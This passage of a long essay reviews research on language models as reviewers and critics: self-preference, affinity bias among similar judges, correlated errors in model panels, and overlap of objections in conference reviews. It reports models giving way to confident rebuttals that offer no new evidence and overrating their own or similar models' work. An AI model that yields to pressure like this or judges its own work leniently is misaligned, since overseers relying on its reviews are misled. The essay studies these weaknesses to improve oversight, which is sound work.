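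The models in this experiment are now old, and objections to a theory can't be checked against an answer key. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, came closer to real reviewing by having two models referee papers submitted to ICLR 2025. After the models had scored the papers, the researchers sent them confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence, and the models tended to give way.

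*From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that human reviewers also changed their overall scores after the authors' rebuttal, in 29.7% of reviews and usually by half a point. But real authors often offer a new result or a clarification, so a changed score may be justified.

Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and presenting the disagreement as a side-by-side comparison. If half of a model's first answers were right, their figures imply that about 62% would be right after the comparison, 61% after a user's full argument and 59% after a flat assertion. The comparison improves overall accuracy only slightly, but it changes which mistakes the model makes. The model keeps 69 of every 100 right answers after the comparison, against 24 after the assertion, but it also keeps more of its wrong answers. An author who uses the comparison will therefore spend more time on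 false alarms but lose fewer valid objections, which is usually a good trade.

Using a fresh critic also removes the history of the discussion. In *ProofCouncil*, a long-running critic accepted seven versions of a proof that a fresh critic rejected. The same pressure to agree may have influenced the long-running critic, although the experiment can't confirm this.

### When a model reviews its own work

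Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own or similar models' text above its merit. Panickssery and colleagues helped establish the idea in 2024 by having models compare news summaries. The models tended to choose their own, and those that were better at recognising their own writing did so more strongly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) offers a simpler mechanism. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so it also assigns high probability to its own text. If its ratings favour probable text, it will overrate what it wrote, whether or not it recognises the text.

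Early studies of self-preference could not always tell bias from good judgement, because a model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) addressed this by using questions with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because those answers were correct. Harmful self-preference, where a model chooses its own wrong answer, was most common when the model had done badly on the task.

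This finding still has two possible explanations. Suppose a model drafts a theory that depends on a hidden assumption, then misses that assumption when it reviews the theory. The model may be biased towards its own text, in which case it would have caught the same assumption in someone else's theory. Or it may have a blind spot, in which case it would have missed the assumption no matter who wrote the theory. Even an impartial critic can therefore miss the same faults as the proposer if it has the same blind spots.

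Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to separate the two. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally wrong answer from another model and measured again. If the judge favours the replacement just as strongly, it isn't favouring itself.

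In 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained when another model's wrong answer replaced the judge's own. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5% and other models' with 35.2%, because it couldn't tell which answer was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 62.0% and other models' with 42.7%. The difference of 19.3 percentage points looks like real bias, but it comes from only 50 questions. Using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge hardly changed the overall result.

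Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, using GPT-5 to judge which summaries were better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but they chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This experiment was one of the first to suggest self-preference, but it does not show it once the control is in place. Bias remains on some other tasks, especially in larger models.

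MathArena's grading of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows why the control matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave its own proofs 85.7% of the points, while human reviewers gave them 74.4%. It overrated Claude Opus 4.6's proofs even more, giving them 66.1% against the reviewers' 47.0%, so its inflated score for itself need not reflect self-preference. Claude overrated its own proofs by 12 points and Gemini's by 6, which fits self-preference better. With only six problems, neither pattern is conclusive.

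The same ambiguity affects *LLM-REVal* (2025), which simulated a conference where models reviewed papers over several rounds of revision. The model reviewers had accepted every model-written paper from the original batch by the third round, but 5% of the human-written papers had still not been accepted after the sixth. The reviewers may have favoured text like their own, or the remaining human papers may have been weaker. In the second round, revised human papers gained slightly more than model-written ones, 0.36 points against 0.30.

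### Why the remedies differ

Rewording a text to disguise its source might reduce bias. MathArena had a model rewrite all the Olympiad proofs in a standard format before grading, but did not test whether this reduced self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines two other possible remedies for open-ended tasks, changing the style of the responses and changing the data used in the later stages of training. None of this would help much with a blind spot, because rewording the text leaves the hidden assumption in place.

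*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control, the results were inconsistent, and the Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned. They did not test the specialised reasoning models of 2026, so it remains open whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Asking for reasoning before the verdict is still sensible because it improved judgements of philosophical critiques, but it doesn't make a model a neutral reviewer of its own work.

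*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one model, or a family of related models, for judging and keeping it out of the writing. It also warns that the bias may persist even with a separate judge, because models share much of their training text.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether two models differ enough for one to check the other independently. They first needed a measure of similarity that accounts for accuracy, because two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right.

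Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the probabilities that two models give to the options in multiple-choice questions. Suppose one model gives options A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If each picked an option at random with these probabilities, they would agree with probability

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

The average of this figure over all the questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. They could both be right, or both be wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option, and every question has *k* options, then

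expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1),

and

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The last formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa. If two models always give one option a probability of 1 and are right on 70% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A value of zero would mean that they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value that they agree less often.

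CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, which some older measures do not. But it assumes that independent models make mistakes on random questions and choose each wrong option equally often. Two models that fail on the same hard questions can therefore have a positive CAPA without any common origin. CAPA is more useful for comparing pairs of models on the same questions than for deciding whether a particular pair is independent.

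Goel and colleagues then had nine judges assess 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. The judges marked each free-text answer right or wrong without an answer key.

The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right against 41%. Across all the judges, the average correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge was 0.84.

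Some of this correlation could reflect quality, since accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated the partial correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge, controlling for the model's accuracy. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was statistically significant for every judge. A second analysis estimated the effects of accuracy and similarity together and found that both mattered, with accuracy mattering more for the more capable judges.

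Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with human interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But shared errors could produce much of the same pattern. The judges had no answer key, so a judge that made the same mistake as a model would mark that model's answer correct, even without any preference for similar models. Controlling for accuracy doesn't rule this out, because two equally accurate models can differ in how many of the judge's errors they share. One way to separate the two explanations would be to give a judge the same wrong answers written in different models' styles.

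Under either explanation, if a theory came partly from a model, a critic that resembles that model is likely to be too generous, even if the two come from different companies. The author would do better with a critic whose known mistakes differ from that model's, provided it can also follow the argument.

### Names, figures and confident wording

Presentation can influence a critic even when the proposer is a stranger. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, published in August 2026, Emad Alharbi had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The models saw each paper with and without its figures. They also saw it without author details, with authors from prestigious universities, and with authors from invented, obscure-sounding institutions.

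The models gave high scores to almost everything. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 out of 10 to the clear rejections, 5.4 to the borderline papers and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. Without figures, the models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. Alharbi had sorted the papers by human score, so the human averages were bound to differ, but useful model scores should have risen at least somewhat with them.

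Adding the figures raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2, although the models then found fewer errors. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway, even though the review form told the models to write "not assessable". A specific comment about part of a paper is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer examined it.

An added instruction to check numbers and figures against the rest of the paper raised the share of planted errors found from 12.1% to 22.2%. Both rates are well below those of the best critics of 2026, which find most planted errors, but the improvement is consistent with other tests, where detailed instructions had larger effects. Adding a model as editor was less useful. The editor read the paper and both reviews, and its decision matched the conference's in 60.6% of cases. Accepting every paper with an average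 model score of at least 6 matched the conference just as often, so the editor showed no gain over the reviewers' scores alone.

The authors' institutions made practically no difference. Qwen gave average scores of 7.43 without author details, 7.44 with prestigious universities and 7.38 with obscure institutions, and error detection did not change significantly for either model. But Wang and colleagues found that their two model referees favoured prestigious institutions. They used different models, and papers from a year earlier, and either difference might explain the disagreement. An author can remove names from a draft in a moment, without waiting for researchers to settle the question.

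Wang and colleagues also found that their referees penalised cautious writing. This could push authors to overstate their conclusions, a fault that a structural review is supposed to catch. *Beyond Imitation* reports that text written to influence model reviewers strongly affected every review system it tested. An author who wants to learn whether a theory holds up can ignore the score and ask for objections to particular claims, because the author can check each objection against the argument.

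## What agreement among several models is worth

An author who doubts one model's verdict can ask nine models to review the same theory and count their verdicts. The usual argument for this is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is right, by majority vote. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is more than a half, and the members judge independently. Then a larger group is more likely to be right, and a very large one is almost certain to be. With *p* = 0.7, a majority of three is right with probability

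0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The figure is 90.1% for nine members. For fourteen, with ties broken at random, it is 93.8%, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026).

If *p* is below a half, the theorem implies that adding critics makes the majority less likely to be right. If nine independent critics each notice a certain kind of hidden premise 40% of the time, a majority of them would notice it only 27% of the time. So majority voting is a poor way to look for faults that most critics miss.

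*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original assumptions: voters are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, and each chooses between two options. The theorem still holds when competence varies somewhat, but independence is harder to relax. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in tension.

This can happen, for example, when two thirds of the questions are easy, so that each voter is right on them 90% of the time, and one third are misleading, so that each is right on them 30% of the time. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of a huge group will be right on every easy question and wrong on every misleading one, so it scores 67%, slightly worse than a single voter. The voters are competent over the whole set of questions, but they aren't independent, because one voter's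 mistake suggests that the question is misleading and that the others are probably wrong too. If we consider only the misleading questions, the voters are independent, but each is right less than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artefact of unjustified premises, though they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

### Three silent critics

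An author usually wants to know how likely a theory is to be flawed after several critics have found nothing. Suppose each critic reports a fatal flaw 70% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, and that before the review a flaw is as likely as not. A critic then stays silent on 30% of flawed theories and 80% of sound ones. After one silent critic, the chance of a flaw is

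0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8) = 27%.

If three critics err independently and all stay silent, it is

0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.8³) = 0.027 / 0.539 = 5%.

If the three always give the same verdict, the second and third add nothing and the chance stays at 27%.

Real critics are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that on half of all theories, whether flawed or sound, the critics give one shared verdict, and on the other half they judge independently. Each critic, taken alone, is as good as before. The chance of a flaw after complete silence is then:

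| Silent critics | Independent | One shared verdict half the time | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 5% | 20% | 27% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 24% | 27% |

In the middle column, nine critics that all report no flaw are less reassuring than three. Each critic wrongly reports a flaw in a sound theory a fifth of the time, so nine independent critics would rarely all report none, even if the theory were sound. Their agreement therefore suggests that they are giving one shared verdict, which counts as evidence from only one critic.

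Sasahara and colleagues point out that, from the verdicts alone, a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one. They also calculate that if fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, at least two should be on each side in about 95% of cases. The members of a panel that splits this way much less often may share errors, although easy questions and unequal accuracy can also reduce the number of splits. A single unanimous verdict could have any of these causes, so an author can only make this comparison over many theories.

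### The effective number of reviewers

Statisticians met this problem long ago in opinion surveys, where ten people from one village provide less information about a country than ten people from ten villages. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Leslie Kish's formula for surveys gives that number for a panel of reviewers:

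*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Here *n*_eff is the effective number of reviewers, *k* is the actual number, and φ is the average correlation between the error records of all pairs of reviewers. Each reviewer's record has a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The panel counts as *k* reviewers if φ is 0 and as one reviewer if φ is 1.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by *k*. If the votes are correlated, the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) times larger than that, so the average is only as precise as one taken over *n*_eff independent votes. For nine reviewers with a mean correlation of 0.391,

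*n*_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

As *k* grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Five reviewers are worth 1.95 independent votes, and four more would add less than a quarter of a vote in total.

An average correlation between pairs of critics doesn't determine how often all nine fail together. Using the effective number, 2.18, as the number of critics in the calculation about silent critics gives an 11% chance of a flaw after all nine stay silent. But if the nine give one shared verdict on 39.1% of theories and judge independently on the rest, their correlation is also 0.391, and the chance of a flaw is 23%. The effective number is a good warning against treating nine critics as nine independent checks, but it is a poor substitute for knowing how often a unanimous panel is wrong.

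### Kohli's nine judges

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which used nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models read pairs of sentences from a dataset called MNLI and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For every pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The study used 1,000 items from MNLI and 1,000 from each of two other datasets: SNLI, which has the same task with different sentences, and AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose which of two explanations fits a story better.

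Judges might err together because some items are hard for everyone. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, and estimated how often each judge confused one answer with another in each group. Kohli then simulated judges that had these error rates but voted independently. On MNLI, the simulated panels were right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time. Shared difficulty, measured this way, explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

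Even unanimous verdicts were unreliable. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If equally accurate judges had made their errors independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better:

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective number |
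|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct answers to know which judge was best, and an author choosing a critic for a new theory doesn't have them.

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers or the randomness of the models' output left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and made the panel less accurate. An author therefore can't expect more reasoning to produce nine independent opinions, even if it helps an individual critic.

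Kohli also estimates that a panel of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models. This probably overstates people's advantage, because the answer they chose most often was counted as correct. Their most popular answer therefore could not be wrong, whereas the models could all favour a wrong one.

Kohli also did not track individuals across items. The estimate comes from ten answers drawn at random for each item from the pool of 100, so it can't show whether, say, colleagues trained in one department share their mistakes.

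The standard also affects the models' results. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of these fewer than half of the people had chosen the official answer, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Ambiguity only partly explains the shared errors, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. A harder problem is that sentences that are easy for people can mislead models. Kohli's simulation would count the resulting mistakes as dependence between judges, though they might equally reflect a difficulty that only models face. Either way, an author relying on nine models gets no warning of a fault that they all miss.

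### Better models and different companies

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% of the time on another. Most questions on the second leaderboard had ten options, and random guessing there would give 12.7% agreement. On the first leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

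Accuracy mattered more there than which company made the models. According to the regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. If each model were one standard deviation more accurate, that would rise to about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. Part of the effect of accuracy may come from the tests, since the questions that good models still miss are those with an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistaken answer key.

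In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a similar pattern with newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, so together the three were worth 1.41 independent judges. The correlation among leading models barely changed after adjusting for how difficult the items were for a group of smaller models.

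Those smaller models made different mistakes. Combining five of them with six leading models raised the effective number to 3.83, but the combined panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the combined panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding a weak critic can increase independence and still make the vote less accurate, so *n*_eff does not measure competence.

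The average correlation can also miss a small group of judges that fail together. When Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key to imitate such a group, the effective number implied by the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though majority decisions became less reliable.

Studies disagree about how much it helps to choose models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Using models from several companies is still sensible when it costs nothing, but an author can't assume that those models are independent.

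### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tried a similar strategy decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that several fail on the same input is tiny.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written separately by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs.

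Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Roughly half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

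Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second suggestion might also help explain why more accurate language models share more of their errors, though nobody has shown that training works this way.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, later argued that engineers can't simply assume that versions of life-critical software fail independently. A second version can still be useful, but engineers have to measure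 how often versions fail together before they calculate how safe the system is.

### Using the pattern of agreement

If someone knows how judges depend on one another, that knowledge can improve the final decision. Imagine three critics, A, B and C. B and C agree on 90% of sound theories but only 30% of flawed ones, and when they agree, they are as likely to object as to stay silent. Both therefore object to 45% of sound theories and 15% of flawed ones. If A, who is right 60% of the time whether a theory is sound or flawed, stays silent while B and C object, the majority says that the theory is flawed. But the odds that it is sound are

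(0.45 / 0.15) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 4.5 to 1,

assuming that both possibilities were equally likely at the start and that A judges independently of the other two. The agreement between B and C is itself a sign of a sound theory.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use this kind of information. Ising models come from physics, where they describe how the atoms in a magnet influence one another. Let *J*ᵢ be 1 if judge *i* votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For each true label, yes or no, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

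exp(Σ *h*ᵢ*J*ᵢ + Σ *W*ᵢⱼ*J*ᵢ*J*ⱼ),

where the second sum covers each pair of judges once. The number *h*ᵢ describes judge *i*'s own tendency to vote yes, and a positive *W*ᵢⱼ makes it more likely that judges *i* and *j* vote yes together. If *W* differs between the two labels, agreement between a pair of judges is evidence in its own right, as with B and C. If *W* is the same for both, the best rule is a weighted vote.

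The method needs no answer key. A program guesses the true labels, fits *h* and *W* to those guesses, uses the result to improve the guesses, and repeats. With ten judges, the accuracies were:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Ising, same *W* | Ising, different *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
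| Is a summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's finding that better ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. But the methods behind that figure either assume independence or weight judges by accuracy alone. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations, which closed 20.6% of the gap on one dataset and did worse than a simple majority vote on another. The two papers also use different tasks and measures. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their Ising model with other voting methods but do not report how the best single judge performed, so that judge could be more accurate than the Ising model.

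No formula applied to the votes can tell a sound theory from a flawed one if nine judges give both the same votes. An Ising model can use information that a majority vote discards, but it can't add an objection that no judge raised. Hossain and colleagues tried other methods that account for dependence, and in 11 tests on factual claims and code, none met their criteria for improving on a simple majority.

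A panel of correlated judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. But methods that account for this dependence have to estimate the pattern of agreement from many similar items, and an author with one new theory has only one. The Ising results in the table used between 1,000 and 3,000 items.

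### From votes to critiques

All these experiments, like the tests of debate and voting, use questions whose answers a computer can compare. But a critique's value depends mostly on its reasons, and two critics can reach the same verdict when only one has a good reason, as with the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument.

A good objection doesn't need a majority. If one critic in nine finds a counterexample and the author can verify it, the theory is refuted, however the other eight voted. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured how much this matters on questions with known answers by running 13 small open models up to 30 times each. On school mathematics problems, a single run was right 34.3% of the time on average. At least one of 30 runs was right 54.4% of the time, but voting produced almost none of that improvement.

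Even so, 30 independent runs with that success rate would almost always have included a right answer, but on nearly half of the problems all 30 were wrong. Repeating the same critic may therefore uncover some new faults, but it will keep missing others however often the author runs it. The extra runs also produce more false alarms. In the earlier example, where each critic objects to a fifth of sound theories, nine independent critics would raise at least one false alarm for 87% of sound theories.

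Shared errors matter most when critics find no flaws. A checked counterexample is equally strong evidence if all the critics have the same training, but their failure to find flaws is much weaker evidence that a proposal is sound. An unchecked objection repeated by several critics falls between these cases, because they may all have misread the same sentence.

Nobody seems to have measured the effective number of reviewers for structural critiques of theories, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ on open-ended tasks. The few related results are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that the limitations models named in biomedical papers were more alike than those experts named. In one case in *PRISM* (2026), however, a model and three human reviewers had only two of 20 valid flaws in common. Neither result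 shows how often critics miss the same fatal flaw.

Litvak's planted errors give a rough hint about whether models miss errors independently. At the four detection rates given earlier, two of them for the same model, four independent critics would all have missed about three of the 100 errors. Litvak's systems all missed the same seven deletions. They may share a blind spot, or missing text may just be hard to notice. People would have to look for the same errors to show which explanation is right.

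A proper test would give several critics a few hundred theories, some sound and some with a known fault, and record which faults each critic missed and which sound steps it attacked. Researchers would need to measure how correlated the critics' errors are separately for misses and false alarms, because critics might share one kind of error and not the other. They would also need to report results for each kind of fault, because a single average would hide differences between them. For example, nine critics could be worth five independent reviewers for algebra errors but barely more than one for hidden premises.

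## Whether model reviewers raise the same objections

Some researchers compare the reviewers' objections, because a count of verdicts doesn't show whether those objections were the same. They split each review into separate objections, match the ones that make the same point, and count the matches.

### How to count a shared objection

Take the company that called its model honest because it gave no false answers to 500 factual questions. Here are two short reviews of its framework, already split into problems:

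| Part of the framework | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of honesty | A model that tells the truth only when it recognises a test would pass | |
| Definition of honesty | A model that refuses to answer anything would pass | |
| Test resembles real use | Nobody in the test hopes for a particular answer | Customers often want to hear something, but testers don't |
| Test resembles real use | The test never asks about the model's own actions | |
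| Test resembles real use | | The questions are short, while real conversations are long |
| Test result | | The company has not published the model's answers |

The two objections about users' wishes count as one shared problem, despite the different wording, because a single fix would answer both. The objections about the model's own actions and about long conversations attack the same assumption but need different fixes, so they count separately. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter review:

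overlap = 1 / 3 = 33%.

Dividing by the shorter list prevents a long review from lowering the figure just by being long. But a review with a single objection will score 100% against any longer review that contains it. Dividing by all six distinct problems instead would give 17%. If we counted parts of the framework rather than problems, each review would cover two parts and they would share one, giving 50%. Overlap figures are therefore not comparable between studies that calculate them differently.

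Reviewers agree most when their objections are grouped into broad categories. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews of 300 ICLR papers and found that people and models often raised the same themes, such as theoretical analysis and clarity. However, two reviewers who both criticize a paper's clarity may be objecting to different sentences.

### Why good critics overlap

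Independent critics can raise mostly the same objections because they are both good at finding faults, so high overlap does not show that they share errors. Suppose a theory has ten equally visible faults, and two independent critics each find nine and raise no false alarms. They will agree on 8.1 faults on average, an overlap of 90%. If each finds only three, they will agree on 0.9 on average, an overlap of 30%. In this simple case, overlap equals recall, the share of faults each critic finds. If the two better critics always missed the same fault, their overlap would rise only from 90% to 100%.

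Independence depends on which faults both critics miss and which sound steps both attack. Missed faults don't appear in a list of objections, so low overlap between two lists doesn't rule out a shared blind spot. Suppose another theory has 20 minor faults and one fatal hidden premise that neither critic can detect. If each critic lists five of the minor faults at random, about 25% of each list will also appear in the other. The author will receive almost nine different objections, none of them about the premise, and may think the theory has been thoroughly examined.

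If two critics find faults independently, an author can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many faults remain in a theory, much as ecologists use overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one critic finds eight faults and another finds six, four of which are the same. The second critic found half of the first one's faults, so if the critics are independent, it probably found half of all the faults, which makes twelve in total. The two critics found ten between them, so two should remain. But if both tend to find the same easy faults, the true total is higher, and the estimate leaves out faults that neither can detect. The more blind spots the critics share, the more the estimate will overstate how complete the search is.

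### Reviews for ICLR 2026 and 2027

In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how much objections overlapped in nearly 300,000 ICLR reviews and in reviews from two other conferences and several journals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna first listed the problems in each review and copied a short quotation for each. In a separate run, it grouped the problems raised about each paper, using only these lists. Its instructions were to keep two problems separate if it was unsure that one fix would resolve both.

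Average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Both sets of reviews date from the discussion phase, before the final decisions, so the two years are comparable. Reviews raised about the same number of problems in both years, 7.2 each in 2026 and 7.3 in 2027. But when a paper already had two reviews, a third added 6.12 new problems in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027. About three quarters of the third reviewer's objections were still new in 2027.

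Gusev checked the extraction against reviews that people had split into separate criticisms. Luna's quotations matched 96.7% of the 1,930 criticisms in one set. No comparable human labels exist for the matching, so three other models repeated it. A majority of them agreed with 83.6% of Luna's matches, and Luna found 78.4% of the majority's matches. Each of the four models also did the whole analysis on a smaller sample, and all of them found a rise of 7.0 to 9.6 points between 2026 and 2027. They found almost no overlap between reviews of different papers, so they weren't simply matching any criticism with any other. But the four models may share a tendency to merge or separate the wrong objections, as Gusev acknowledges, and only people could check for that.

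### Whether model-written reviews explain the rise

MELD, a program that detects model-written text, flagged 44.6% of the 2026 reviews and 62.7% of the 2027 reviews. In 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped by 27.5% on average, and two unflagged ones by 14.5%. Some of this difference comes from the papers, since reviewers are more likely to agree about a paper with an obvious problem. When Gusev compared flagged and unflagged pairs of reviews of the same paper, the gap shrank to 4.5 points for 2026 and 2027 together. It was 3.0 points in 2024–2025 and 5.4 in the journals.

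A common writing style could produce this gap without any shared objections, by making two reviews easier to match. To test this, Gusev had Luna reword human reviews written before 2023 while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points and rewriting the reviews from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style can explain only part of the gap.

If MELD were flagging people who tend to raise common objections, whether or not they use a model, the gap should also appear in reviews from before ChatGPT. When Gusev treated the 45% of those reviews with the highest MELD scores as flagged, the gap was −3.3 points in 2020 and 0.2 points in 2023. A gap also appeared at all three conferences with a second detector, which flagged far fewer recent reviews.

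Flagged reviews seem to repeat one another more, but this doesn't prove that using a model is the cause, because reviewers choose whether to use one. MELD also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. The overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8% to 14.5%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 9.3 points. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take objections from a model and put them in their own words, which no text detector can catch. ICLR also changed its 2027 form, asking reviewers for "critical weaknesses" instead of weaknesses. This may have steered them towards the same main problems, and Gusev's tests do not isolate the effect of the change.

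Gusev also did not check whether the shared objections were correct. If models helped reviewers find real faults they would previously have missed, overlap would rise because the reviews had improved.

In experiments where models write whole reviews, there is no uncertainty about who wrote what. According to Gusev, *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that model-written reviews are more alike than human ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 21% between pairs of model reviewers and 3% between pairs of human reviewers on papers from the Nature family of journals.

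### Similar wording and similar scores

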